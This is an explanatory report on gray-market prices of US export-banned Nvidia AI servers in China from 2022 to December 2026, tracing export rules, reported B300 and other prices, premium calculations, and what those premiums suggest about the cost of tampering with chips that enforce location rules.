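# Gray-market prices of export-controlled AI chips and what they imply about the cost of tampering

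## Export controls, gray markets and chips that enforce rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Chinese buyers still get them through resellers, at a markup. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 traders in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. The markup is evidence of what buyers will pay to get round a border control. Engineers have also proposed controls built into the chip that would keep working after the sale. Because chips with such controls are still largely proposals, the markup is the nearest available evidence of what buyers might pay to defeat them.

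### Accelerators and eight-GPU servers

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI computation. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of those multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Most accelerators developed from graphics processing units, and the industry still calls them GPUs. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells them in generations: the A100 belongs to Ampere, the H100 and H200 to Hopper, and the B200 and B300 to Blackwell. A newer generation, Rubin, has followed.

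Export officials have at various times limited how fast a chip can compute, exchange data with neighboring chips (interconnect bandwidth) and read its own memory (memory bandwidth). The B300 is strong on all three. It has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and performs 14 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, a low-precision format suited to running trained models, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026).

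The data-center models are usually sold in eight-GPU servers, which connect the GPUs with fast links and add processors, memory and networking. Most price reports quote a figure for the whole server. The law covers both servers and chips, since the first American rule created one control category for high-performance chips and another for computers and assemblies that contain them (DLA Piper, 2022).

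### Washington's controls from 2022

In late August 2022 the US government sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On October 7 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued a general rule. BIS (2022) said it was concerned about uses in weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. On paper, the rule's license requirement was less strict than a ban. In practice, officials reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they refused unless the applicant could show good reason to approve.

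The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips. For about a year, Nvidia lawfully sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same computing speed but slower data exchange. Buyers lost some efficiency in very large clusters and little in small ones.

BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023, by dropping interconnect speed from the test. Nvidia had designed its Chinese models around that parameter, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The new test used total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a license if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more and also had a high performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the silicon. BIS said it added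 the density test because buyers could otherwise assemble the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter. The A800 and H800 both fell under the new rule.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow enough at computation to comply with the export rules but kept fast memory, which is very important for running AI models. Nvidia sold it until April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both combined, and that officials feared the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

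This ban was short-lived. DIGITIMES noted that Washington had eased the H20 restrictions by July 2025. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that Washington later struck a deal under which Nvidia and AMD would give it a share of certain chip sales to China. During the ban, Chinese distributors began offering the far stronger B200, which the United States had never allowed into China.

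A larger reversal came on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a full-strength Hopper chip, to "approved customers" in China (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, 2026). The same day, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a ring accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China. The Wire China observed that many of them were H200s.

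The legal text took effect on January 15, 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The conditions are heavy:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
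- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The recipient must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

Eligible chips also pass through the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan and incur a 25 percent tariff there.

The concession covers only exports from the United States to end users in China and Macau. Officials still presume denial of requests to send an H200 to China from a third country, to transfer one between owners inside China, or to sell one to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Whether an H200 in a Chinese data center is legal can therefore depend on the route it took to get there.

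The concession still does not cover Blackwell chips. The B300's 14,000 trillion four-bit operations per second give it a score of 56,000 under the method above, more than two and a half times the limit for case-by-case review. Nvidia sought permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never granted it, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In November 2026 BIS extended its restrictions with an interim rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in data centers abroad. American policy on the B200 and B300 has been steady since their release, while policy on the Hopper chips has changed direction several times in four years. The price of a Blackwell server is therefore easier to interpret as the price of a banned good than that of a Hopper server.

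### A second government restricts supply

Lawyers cited in the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) said that receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China as long as someone pays the border tariffs. Anyone who sells or sends the chips into China breaks American rules. Most of the legal risk therefore falls on the people upstream of the final buyer, but buyers face some too. Reuters' sources in The Standard said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions.

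Beijing has nonetheless limited imports, chiefly to build up domestic chipmakers such as Huawei. It urged companies to avoid the H20 after Washington had let the chip back in. The H200 was delayed longer, and as of April 2026 Nvidia had shipped none to China because the two governments disagreed over the conditions of sale. By July Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent, two of the largest Chinese internet companies, took the first deliveries in August, when Beijing loosened its block. Most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

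By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. Nvidia then announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts the company's sales of those products to China at $2.4 billion in the preceding quarter, which includes the whole Hopper family and not only the H200.

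Washington withheld Blackwell chips such as the B300, while Beijing held up the H200, a Hopper chip that Washington had agreed to release. Reuters named uncertainty over the H200 among the causes of the jump in B300 prices in early 2026, because companies that cannot get the licensed chip bid for the banned one. Some part of what a Chinese buyer pays above the American price therefore results from decisions in Beijing. Treating the whole premium as the cost of evading American law would overstate that cost, by an amount that nobody has measured.

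### The gray market and diversion

The gray market is the resale of controlled chips outside authorized channels. News reports often call it the black market, and some use both names. "Gray" fits somewhat better, because the final sale is lawful where it happens and the law is broken earlier in the supply chain. The hardware is genuine, but Nvidia refuses to service or support it. A gray-market server is therefore worth less than an authorized one, yet buyers pay more for it.

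The gray market gets its chips through diversion, which means moving a lawfully bought chip to a destination or user that the license rules forbid. The first sale can look like any other. *5G CATS* (2026), by Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, electrical engineers at Texas A&M University, starts from the weakness that export controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. In the cases the paper reviews, investigators reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later.

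Enforcement therefore falls on people and companies. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes the most prominent case so far, in which prosecutors in March 2026 charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to route servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty. Traders who take that sort of risk raise their prices to compensate, and the final buyer pays the difference. Once a server reaches China, though, the American rule does nothing to limit its performance.

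### Governed chips and tampering

A governed chip is an accelerator with built-in functions that enforce or report on rules, such as where the chip may be or whether its owner needs a current license to operate it. *5G CATS* describes a detailed design that covers both. A radio in the same package as the GPU answers timed messages that a verifier, such as a regulator, sends through a nearby 5G base station whose position the verifier knows. Because signals travel at a known speed, the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Each time the chip passes, the verifier sends it a lease, which is a short-lived signed permission to compute. If the checks fail or stop, the current lease runs out and the chip halts until it passes again.

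Rajaraman and colleagues tested the timing in network simulations and did not build a chip, so the design illustrates the idea but does not show that a product is near. Ordinary monitoring software is weaker. Nvidia offers a service that reports on the status of a customer's chips, but the customer runs it and can choose not to use it. Legislators have also taken an interest, and the Chip Security Act was among the chip bills before Congress in spring 2026.

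Tampering means altering a governed chip so that its rule-enforcing functions no longer work, whereas diversion changes only where a chip is. An ordinary B300 server still works after diversion. If its chips enforced a location rule, it would stop computing, and the buyer would have to pay for tampering as well as diversion to get the working server that the border price buys today.

The *5G CATS* design assumes a tamper-resistant package. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree and depends on how much time, skill and money an attempt would take. To decide how much resistance is enough, a designer needs a rough idea of what an attacker would spend. Gray-market prices might help, since the amount buyers pay to evade a border control may indicate how much they would pay to evade a control inside the chip.

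There is good reason to expect a connection between gray-market prices and what buyers would spend on tampering. In both cases the buyer wants a working accelerator in a place where the US government does not want one, and moving the obstacle from the border into the chip does not make the accelerator worth more to the buyer. But a price shows only that the buyer was willing to pay at least that much, and the buyer's maximum could be much higher. A trader also has to pay freight and take a risk on every server, whereas a method of tampering might be expensive to develop and cheap to repeat. In that case, a buyer of ten thousand chips could afford a method that a buyer of eight could not, even if both had paid the same price per chip.

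## Reported prices from 2022 to December 2026

No one publishes official prices for banned accelerators, so the record consists of prices that journalists have collected from traders. The earliest come from a visit to Shenzhen in June 2023, eight months after the first US rule restricting these chips. Most are asking prices, which buyers may not have paid. A few come from signed contracts or completed shipments and deserve more weight.

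Chinese sellers mostly quote prices in yuan. Where a source gives no dollar figure or an incorrect one, the conversions below use 7 yuan to the dollar up to mid-2026 and 6.7 from August 2026, in line with the rates in reports from those months.

### A100 and H100 prices, 2023 to 2024

The first figures come from a Reuters report quoted by T0@st, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp. Reporters looking for banned chips in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, found two vendors offering small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, "double the usual price". In Hong Kong, the startup Pantheon Lab tried to buy two to four A100s, and vendors asked HK$150,000 ($19,150) per card, without warranty or support. The prices in the two cities differed by less than 5 percent, which suggests that a going price existed even then. That price covered only the card, not the server needed to run it.

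A year later, a Wall Street Journal investigation found more than 70 distributors advertising openly, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). Some offered complete servers with eight high-end chips, "worth around $300,000", or about $37,500 per GPU including a share of the rest of the server. Buyers could usually get their hardware within weeks. Semafor does not name the chip model, but the H100 was Nvidia's leading accelerator at the time.

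A deal from April 2024 points to a higher price. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* reports that a trader gave the New York Times evidence of a $103 million shipment from Hong Kong to the mainland that month. It contained over 2,000 top-end Nvidia chips, so the average price was at most $51,500 per chip. Semafor described the server as "worth" $300,000, which could mean either the Chinese asking price or the server's ordinary value, so the shipment is probably the better guide to what a buyer paid. Several traders told the Times that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, which would cost $10 million to $15 million at the shipment's average price.

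### Blackwell, Hopper and older hardware, 2025 to 2026

Blackwell servers appeared on the gray market within months of their release. In early 2025 distributors said an eight-GPU Blackwell server could fetch more than $600,000 in China, according to ARPU's *US Export Controls Fail to Stop Flow of Nvidia AI Chips*. By July the price was lower, at 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000) for a server with eight B200s, according to Financial Times findings cited in Digitimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. The Financial Times put this at 50 percent above the standard price, which implies a standard price of roughly $280,000 to $330,000.

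The July figure is among the best supported in the record because the Financial Times drew on dozens of sales contracts and company filings as well as interviews. One distributor, Gate of the Era, sold several hundred of these systems for a total of nearly $400 million. At the reported prices, that total would buy about 800 to 950 servers, which is roughly consistent with "several hundred" but at the high end. The apparent fall since the start of the year is less certain because it depends on a single loose figure from unnamed distributors, who may have meant a different Blackwell model.

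H200s were for sale on the gray market while Washington and Beijing argued over legal shipments. In January 2026, when Chinese customs was holding H200s at the border, resellers were asking about $330,000 for an eight-GPU server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The Post put this at 50 percent above Nvidia's list price for China, not its American price, so the China list price must have been about $220,000.

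In mid-2026 the Financial Times spoke to Chinese traders again and found that even servers with the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, had risen from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. That article converts 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in its headline and $67,000 in its text. At 7 yuan to the dollar, it is about $86,000.

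If those servers held eight GPUs, as the standard model does, the late-2025 price was about $3,600 per A100. That is less than a fifth of what vendors in Huaqiangbei asked in 2023, but they were selling bare cards that may well have been new, and the chip had since aged. By mid-2026 the price had risen to about $10,700 per GPU, roughly what Reuters had treated as normal for the A100 three years earlier.

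The same traders said the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a Blackwell card that Nvidia makes for powerful desktop computers, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000. Over roughly the same half-year, the A100 server tripled in price and the RTX 6000 Pro reached 2.6 times its starting price, while the far more powerful B300 server doubled. The upper ends of these ranges are the highest quotes, so the typical increases were probably smaller.

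| Date | Product | Price in local currency | Price in dollars | Comparison price in the same report | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card, Shenzhen | – | $20,000 | About $10,000 (implied) | Reuters, via T0@st | Quotes from two vendors |
| June 2023 | A100 card, Hong Kong | HK$150,000 | $19,150 | – | Reuters, via T0@st | Quotes to one buyer |
| April 2024 | Over 2,000 advanced chips | – | $103 million, or at most $51,500 each | – | New York Times, via The Decoder | Shipment |
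| July 2024 | Server with eight high-end chips | – | About $300,000 | – | Wall Street Journal, via Semafor | Sellers' offers |
| Early 2025 | Eight-GPU Blackwell server | – | Over $600,000 | – | ARPU | Distributors' estimate |
| July 2025 | Eight-GPU B200 server | 3–3.5 million yuan | $420,000–490,000 | $280,000–330,000 (implied) | Financial Times, via Digitimes | Contracts, filings and interviews |
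| Late 2025 | A100 server | 200,000 yuan | $29,000 | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | Traders' accounts |
| January 2026 | Eight-GPU H200 server | – | $330,000 | $220,000 (implied list price for China) | South China Morning Post, via Tom's Hardware | Resellers' quotes |
| Start of 2026 | RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 yuan | $7,100 | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | Traders' accounts |
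| Mid-2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan | Up to $86,000 | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | Traders' accounts |
| Mid-2026 | RTX 6000 Pro card | Up to 130,000 yuan | Up to $18,600 | – | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware | Traders' accounts |

### The B300 server

Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025, and more prices exist for it than for any other banned product. In late 2025 an eight-GPU B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. The Chinese price therefore started low, only about $70,000 above the American one, even though the US government had never allowed the B300 into China.

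By the end of April 2026, the price of a B300 server in China had reached about 7 million yuan ($1 million), according to Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen, who relied on four industry sources. Two of those sources put the American price at $550,000. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300", 2026), in the business magazine Caijing, gives a range of 5.5 million to 7 million yuan for that month, based on what several traders told the magazine, so the Reuters figure is at the top of that range. A courier told Caijing that he had handled two B300 servers in March and April and later learned that together they were worth more than 10 million yuan at Shenzhen prices, which is consistent with the range.

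In mid-2026 the price of a B300 server passed 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. According to Thubron, the Financial Times got this figure from interviews with several traders and compared it with an American price of around $400,000. Other outlets put the American price between $500,000 and $600,000, so the calculated premium depends heavily on which American price is used.

Prices then rose faster. Caijing reports quotes above 15 million yuan in September and above 17 million on October 10. On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million. The article calls the unit a rack, but some outlets use that word for eight-GPU servers, and the price falls between the server quotes before and after it.

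Later that month a Washington Post reporter visited Huaqiangbei, the district where Reuters had found A100s in 2023. After making some calls, a seller named Wu quoted 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a server with eight B300s, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet. Other stalls asked between $3 million and $3.4 million. Wu said the same server had cost $2 million two months earlier, which is close to Caijing's September figure. The new quotes came to at least $375,000 per GPU, including a share of the server, compared with the $20,000 that vendors in this market had asked for an A100 card in 2023.

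The New York Post found similar prices on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where an account called "Compute Sisters" promoted a B300 server. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* reports quotes of about $3 million, with some listings at $3.4 million. World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*, a Chinese-language report on the same investigation, reports that one account asked for 23 million yuan and claimed that buyers were already queuing. The New York Post could not verify the listings. It also spoke to a trader who expected the price to reach $4.5 million within two months, but who would gain if buyers hurried.

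### Spot and forward prices

Most of these figures are spot prices, for servers available now. Caijing also gives forward prices, agreed now for delivery weeks later. In early August, Li Ling, who works for a chip-services company, quoted $1.35 million (about 9.06 million yuan) for a server delivered to Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks. On September 8 he showed the magazine a purchase contract at 10.3 million yuan per server, with delivery in 4 to 8 weeks. It is the only signed contract for a B300 server whose price is public in this detail.

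Tax may explain most of the difference between those two forward prices, which Caijing treats as an increase of a million yuan in a month. The contract price includes tax, but the magazine does not say whether the August quote did. Ordinary imports from Hong Kong incur 13 percent value-added tax. Adding that to 9.06 million yuan gives 10.2 million, so the forward price may hardly have moved.

Spot quotes passed 15 million yuan in the same month as the contract, so a buyer who agreed to wait one or two months paid about two-thirds of the price of a server on hand. The discount partly reflects the risk that the server never arrives. Under the September contract, a seller who delivered late owed 5 percent of the contract's value, and a seller who resold the goods to someone else owed 30 percent plus a refund. Zhou Zijie, a middleman, described to Caijing a seller who agrees to a forward price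 of 7 million yuan, only for the spot price to be above 13 million at delivery. The seller can sell to someone else, pay the 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million yuan, and still make almost 4 million more than by honoring the contract. Zhou said that the B300 servers on the spot market came from contracts broken in this way.

Order size may also explain some of the discount. Li said that servers from what he called regular channels came in batches of at least 128. At the contract price, such a batch would cost 1.3 billion yuan, or nearly $200 million. Spot-market buyers want one machine or a few, and they might pay more per server even if sellers always kept their promises.

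A spot quote can also understate what the seller wants. Zhou nearly arranged the purchase of one available server, but its owner would sell it only to a buyer who also signed for eight more on forward terms. The sale fell through because Zhou kept insisting on buying just the one.

For the B300, the reported prices of an eight-GPU server line up as follows.

| Date | Price in yuan | Price in dollars | US price in the same report | Reported by | Basis |
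|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million | $570,000 | $500,000 | Reuters, in The Standard | Industry sources |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million | $790,000–1 million | $550,000 | Caijing | Traders' accounts of spot quotes |
| April 30, 2026 | 7 million | $1 million | $550,000 | Reuters, by Pan and colleagues | Four industry sources |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million | $1.1 million | $400,000 | Financial Times, via Thubron | Interviews with traders |
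| Early August 2026 | 9.06 million | $1.35 million | $550,000 | Caijing | Forward quote, 8–12 weeks |
| September 8, 2026 | 10.3 million with tax | $1.54 million | $550,000 | Caijing | Forward contract, 4–8 weeks |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million | $2.2 million | $550,000 | Caijing | Spot quotes |
| Late September 2026 | – | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | Washington Post, via The Insider | One seller's recollection |
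| October 10, 2026 | Over 17 million | $2.5 million | $550,000 | Caijing | Spot quotes |
| November 9, 2026 | – | $2.8 million | – | Downing | Black-market price |
| Late November 2026 | 20 million | $3 million, up to $3.4 million elsewhere in the market | $500,000–600,000 | Washington Post, via The Insider and Ferreira | Quotes in person |
| Late November 2026 | 23 million | $3.4 million | $550,000 | New York Post, via World Journal | Unverified online listing |

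### The shape of the series

The yuan price of a B300 server rose at least fivefold in about a year, from 4 million to 20 million or more, while the American price rose by about 10 percent. The yuan price rose by about three-quarters between late 2025 and April 2026, only slightly from then until the middle of the year, and steeply after that. If it went from 8 million yuan in June to 15 million in September, it grew by more than 20 percent a month. From September to late November it grew by 15 to 22 percent a month, depending on whether the starting price comes from Caijing's quotes or Wu's memory. The price therefore rose at least as fast in the summer, months before the American rule of November 2026 took effect, as it did in the autumn.

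These growth rates are rough because each data point comes from different sellers. The series has no declines, which could be partly because journalists report doublings but seldom report small falls or quiet months. No prices are available for several months of 2026.

Prices of the older products did fall. The A100 cost twice its normal price in 2023 and was cheap by late 2025. Blackwell servers seem to have become cheaper during the first half of 2025, and the B300 first sold in China for only slightly more than the American price. The multiples of late 2026 are therefore recent. A year earlier, the B300's markup would have suggested that evading the export rules cost a Chinese buyer very little.

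### Renting instead of buying

Rental prices for accelerators don't always follow purchase prices. In 2024 the Financial Times found that Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while American ones charged about $10, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Renting the chips was about 40 percent cheaper in China even though they were under an export ban.

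An eight-card A100 server rented constantly at $6 an hour earns about $52,600 a year. Eight cards at the 2023 quote of $20,000 each would cost $160,000, so an operator would need about three years of constant rental to recover the price of the cards alone, before paying for electricity or the rest of the machine. It seems unlikely that many operators had paid that much. ByteDance, for instance, had bought large numbers of Ampere chips before the 2022 cutoff, as T0@st notes, and those carried no smuggler's markup. Gray-market quotes from 2023 therefore reflect what late, small buyers paid, and much of China's stock of A100s may have cost far less.

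The discount had disappeared by mid-2026, when a Financial Times survey found that GPU rental rates inside China matched or exceeded American ones. Tom's Hardware attributes the earlier discount to abundant smuggled supply. Reuters reported in April that B300 servers had rented for as much as 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month on a one-year contract, or roughly $4.65 per GPU-hour if the server runs constantly. At that rate, three years of rent would have about equaled the purchase price of 7 million yuan.

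In late November, sellers in Shenzhen were raising their prices while rental rates at data centers elsewhere in Asia dipped and their operators looked for American customers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Three people told CNBC that sellers were also offering an unusually large number of GPUs, including thousands of B300s. Two of them said that these chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

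### Buyers from Russia and Iran

Some of the buyers in Shenzhen come from other countries under American controls. Ferreira reports that Jason Cheng, one of the sellers the Washington Post interviewed, named Russians and Iranians among his clients. The Insider reports that such customers have been buying Nvidia chips from one seller for the past four or five years, which would put the first purchases between late 2021 and late 2022, around or somewhat before the first American rule on China.

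Neither account gives a price for these purchases. Russian and Iranian buyers in Huaqiangbei compete with Chinese companies for the same servers, so they probably pay at least the Shenzhen price, and moving the servers onward costs extra. For a B300 server in late November 2026, that would be at least $3 million. This estimate is inferred from the Chinese price. A regular customer might get a discount, and a buyer with fewer alternatives might pay more.

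Russian buyers may also have a source outside China. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, December 1, 2026) reported that the reseller was offering the servers to Russian customers and claimed they were ready to ship. Servers that never enter China could sell for less than the Shenzhen price, since thousands of B300s were on offer outside China that month, or for more, if few sellers were willing to deliver to Russia.

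## From a quoted price to a premium

In late November 2026 Ferreira put the Chinese price of a B300 server at five to six times the American price. About a week later Freedom Bunker (2026), a website relaying figures from the South China Morning Post, put it at 2.5 to 4 times. Sellers' prices barely changed in between. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different American prices as the baseline. Tax and exchange rates also affect the result, and for late 2025 they determine whether the B300 carried a premium.

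### The formulas

Let Q be the quoted price of an eight-GPU server in yuan and E the number of yuan to the dollar. The gray-market price per GPU is then

S = Q ÷ (8 × E).

If the same server costs P dollars in the United States, the legal price per GPU is

L = P ÷ 8.

The premium is S − L, in dollars per GPU, and the price ratio is S/L. If the quote Q includes China's 13 percent value-added tax and the American price includes no tax, Q has to be divided by 1.13 first.

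The premium is the figure to compare with other costs in dollars, such as the cost of tampering with a chip. The ratio is more convenient for comparing products, but products with the same ratio can have very different premiums. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* gives a price of $489,000 for the Blackwell servers of July 2025. At 50 percent above the American price, S was about $61,100 per GPU, L about $40,800 and the premium about $20,400. The H200 servers on offer in January 2026 also cost 50 percent more than the legal price (Nvidia's list price for China), but their premium was only $13,750 per GPU.

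News reports use "premium" and "markup" loosely. Freedom Bunker's "premium" of 2.5 to 4 times and the "5x to 6x markup" in Ferreira's headline are both price ratios (S/L), as the underlying dollar figures show. Strictly, a markup of five times the American price would make the Chinese price six times as high.

Because S and L come from dividing a server's price by eight, each includes an eighth of the cost of the server's other equipment. That cost cancels out in the subtraction only if the Chinese and American machines have similar parts. Confusing two uses of the word "rack" can cause a much larger error, making the price per GPU wrong by a factor of nine. PC Gamer uses the word for a machine the size of a large suitcase that holds eight GPUs, while Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack is two meters tall and holds 72.

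### April 2026

For April 2026, Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported a server price of 7 million yuan in China and about $550,000 in the United States, with an exchange rate of 6.8302 yuan to the dollar. At that rate the server cost about $1,025,000 in China, so S was about $128,100. L was about $68,750, which leaves a premium of about $59,400 and a price ratio of 1.86.

Pan and colleagues do not say whether the 7 million yuan included value-added tax. If it did, the seller kept 6.19 million and passed the rest to the Chinese tax authorities. A lawful import would have incurred the same tax, so the export ban did not cause that part of the price. A consistent comparison would either take the tax out of the Chinese price or add it to the American price.

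| Treatment of tax, April 2026 | S | L | Premium per GPU | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote excludes tax | $128,100 | $68,750 | $59,400 | 1.86 |
| Quote includes tax; tax taken out of S | $113,400 | $68,750 | $44,600 | 1.65 |
| Quote includes tax; tax added to L | $128,100 | $77,700 | $50,400 | 1.65 |

Taking the tax out of S is usually better. A Chinese company with a valid invoice can normally deduct the tax on its purchases from the tax it owes on its sales, so the tax is not a lasting cost. But a buyer of smuggled goods may not get a valid invoice, and would then bear the full tax.

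A 13 percent tax changes the April premium by about a quarter. The premium is the difference between two large numbers, so an error in either one becomes a larger percentage error in the difference. If R is the price ratio, a 1 percent error in S changes the premium by R ÷ (R − 1) percent, which is 2.2 percent for April, when R was 1.86. The error grows very quickly as R approaches 1.

The late-2025 figures for the B300 show how sensitive the premium can be to small errors in price. The server cost about $570,000 in China and $500,000 in the United States, so the premium was $8,750 per GPU and R was 1.14. Each 1 percent error in S changes that premium by about 8 percent. If the Chinese price included tax, removing the tax lowers the premium to roughly $550 per GPU, which is less than the rounding in the two prices.

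The American price is just as uncertain. Using Thubron's mid-2026 price of $400,000 instead of Reuters' $550,000 raises the premium by $18,750 per GPU, whatever the Chinese price. The two prices may not refer to the same machine, because Thubron names the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand server, while Reuters does not name a manufacturer.

Thubron's article also contains a common conversion error. It converts 4 million yuan to $589,000, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, but 8 million yuan to $1.1 million, at about 7.3. The price therefore doubles in yuan but rises only 87 percent in dollars. At the first rate, 8 million yuan would have been nearly $1.2 million. Tom's Hardware also used a rate of about 7.3 to convert the price of A100 servers. The yuan had traded near that level in early 2025, so some writers may have kept using an old rate after it strengthened.

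### December 2026

In early December 2026, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price of a B300 server had held at around 22 million yuan for several weeks, according to Freedom Bunker. The article converts this to $3 million, or $375,000 per GPU, which implies a rate of 7.3 yuan to the dollar. Other reports from the same weeks imply rates between 6.7 and 6.9. At 6.9, the server cost $3.19 million and S was about $398,600. At 6.7, it cost $3.28 million and S was about $410,400. The reported $375,000 per GPU is therefore probably too low by $24,000 to $35,000.

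The choice of American price matters more. Reports in late November still used $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post cited third-party listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the server's manufacturer.

| American server price | L | Premium at S = $375,000 (as reported) | Premium at 6.9 yuan to the dollar | Premium at 6.7 yuan to the dollar | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
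| $550,000 | $68,750 | $306,000 | $330,000 | $342,000 | 5.5–6.0 |
| $770,000 | $96,250 | $279,000 | $302,000 | $314,000 | 3.9–4.3 |
| $1.2 million | $150,000 | $225,000 | $249,000 | $260,000 | 2.5–2.7 |

Using the highest American price instead of the lowest reduces the premium by $81,000 and cuts the price ratio by more than half. Changing the exchange rate from 6.9 yuan per dollar to 6.7 adds only $12,000 to the premium. It is unclear from the resellers' quotes, as reported, whether the 22 million yuan included value-added tax. If it did, every premium in the last two columns falls by another $46,000 or $47,000.

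The listings are probably a better guide to December prices. The Chinese quotes are for single servers, and a listing is closer to what an American buyer of a single server would pay. The $550,000 figure came from industry sources in April and may reflect larger orders. Rental prices also suggest that it was out of date by December. Freedom Bunker, citing the tracker Liquid Compute, gives an American rental rate of $7.19 per hour for a B300 GPU in early December. Eight GPUs rented around the clock at that rate earn about $504,000 a year. At $550,000, a server would pay for itself in 13 months, before the cost of power, space and idle hours. Few sellers would accept that price if they could earn so much by renting the server out.

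But American listings are also asking prices, which buyers may negotiate down. The market outside China was weakening, and some server sellers were offering discounts, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Freedom Bunker cites. American buyers probably paid less than the $1.2 million at the top of the listings, and American prices may have been falling while Chinese prices held steady.

### Differences between the two servers

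Even with the right American price, S − L compares two unequal purchases, because the gray-market GPU comes without the warranty and support. Suppose that 5 percent of GPUs fail during their working life and that the American buyer gets free replacements. The Chinese buyer has to replace a failed GPU at the gray-market price, so the expected loss is 5 percent of S, or about $20,000 per GPU in December. The failure rate is only an assumption, but the loss of the warranty costs more as the gray-market price rises.

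Some sellers offer a partial substitute. According to PC Gamer, distributors in 2025 packaged their servers with the parts and software needed to connect them to an existing data center, and some offered tests to prove that the chips worked. A test on the day of sale reduces the risk of buying a broken machine, but it doesn't protect the buyer if the machine fails six months later.

The hardware may differ as well. The American listings for similar eight-GPU servers varied by $430,000, or about $54,000 per GPU, at least partly because of the choice of manufacturer. Servers with the same GPUs can have different amounts of ordinary memory and storage and different network cards. A buyer who links hundreds of servers to train a large model needs fast network cards, while a buyer of one server may not. Traders' quotes in the press rarely include these details. The calculated premium is too low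 if the server in Shenzhen is more basic than the American one, and too high if it is better equipped.

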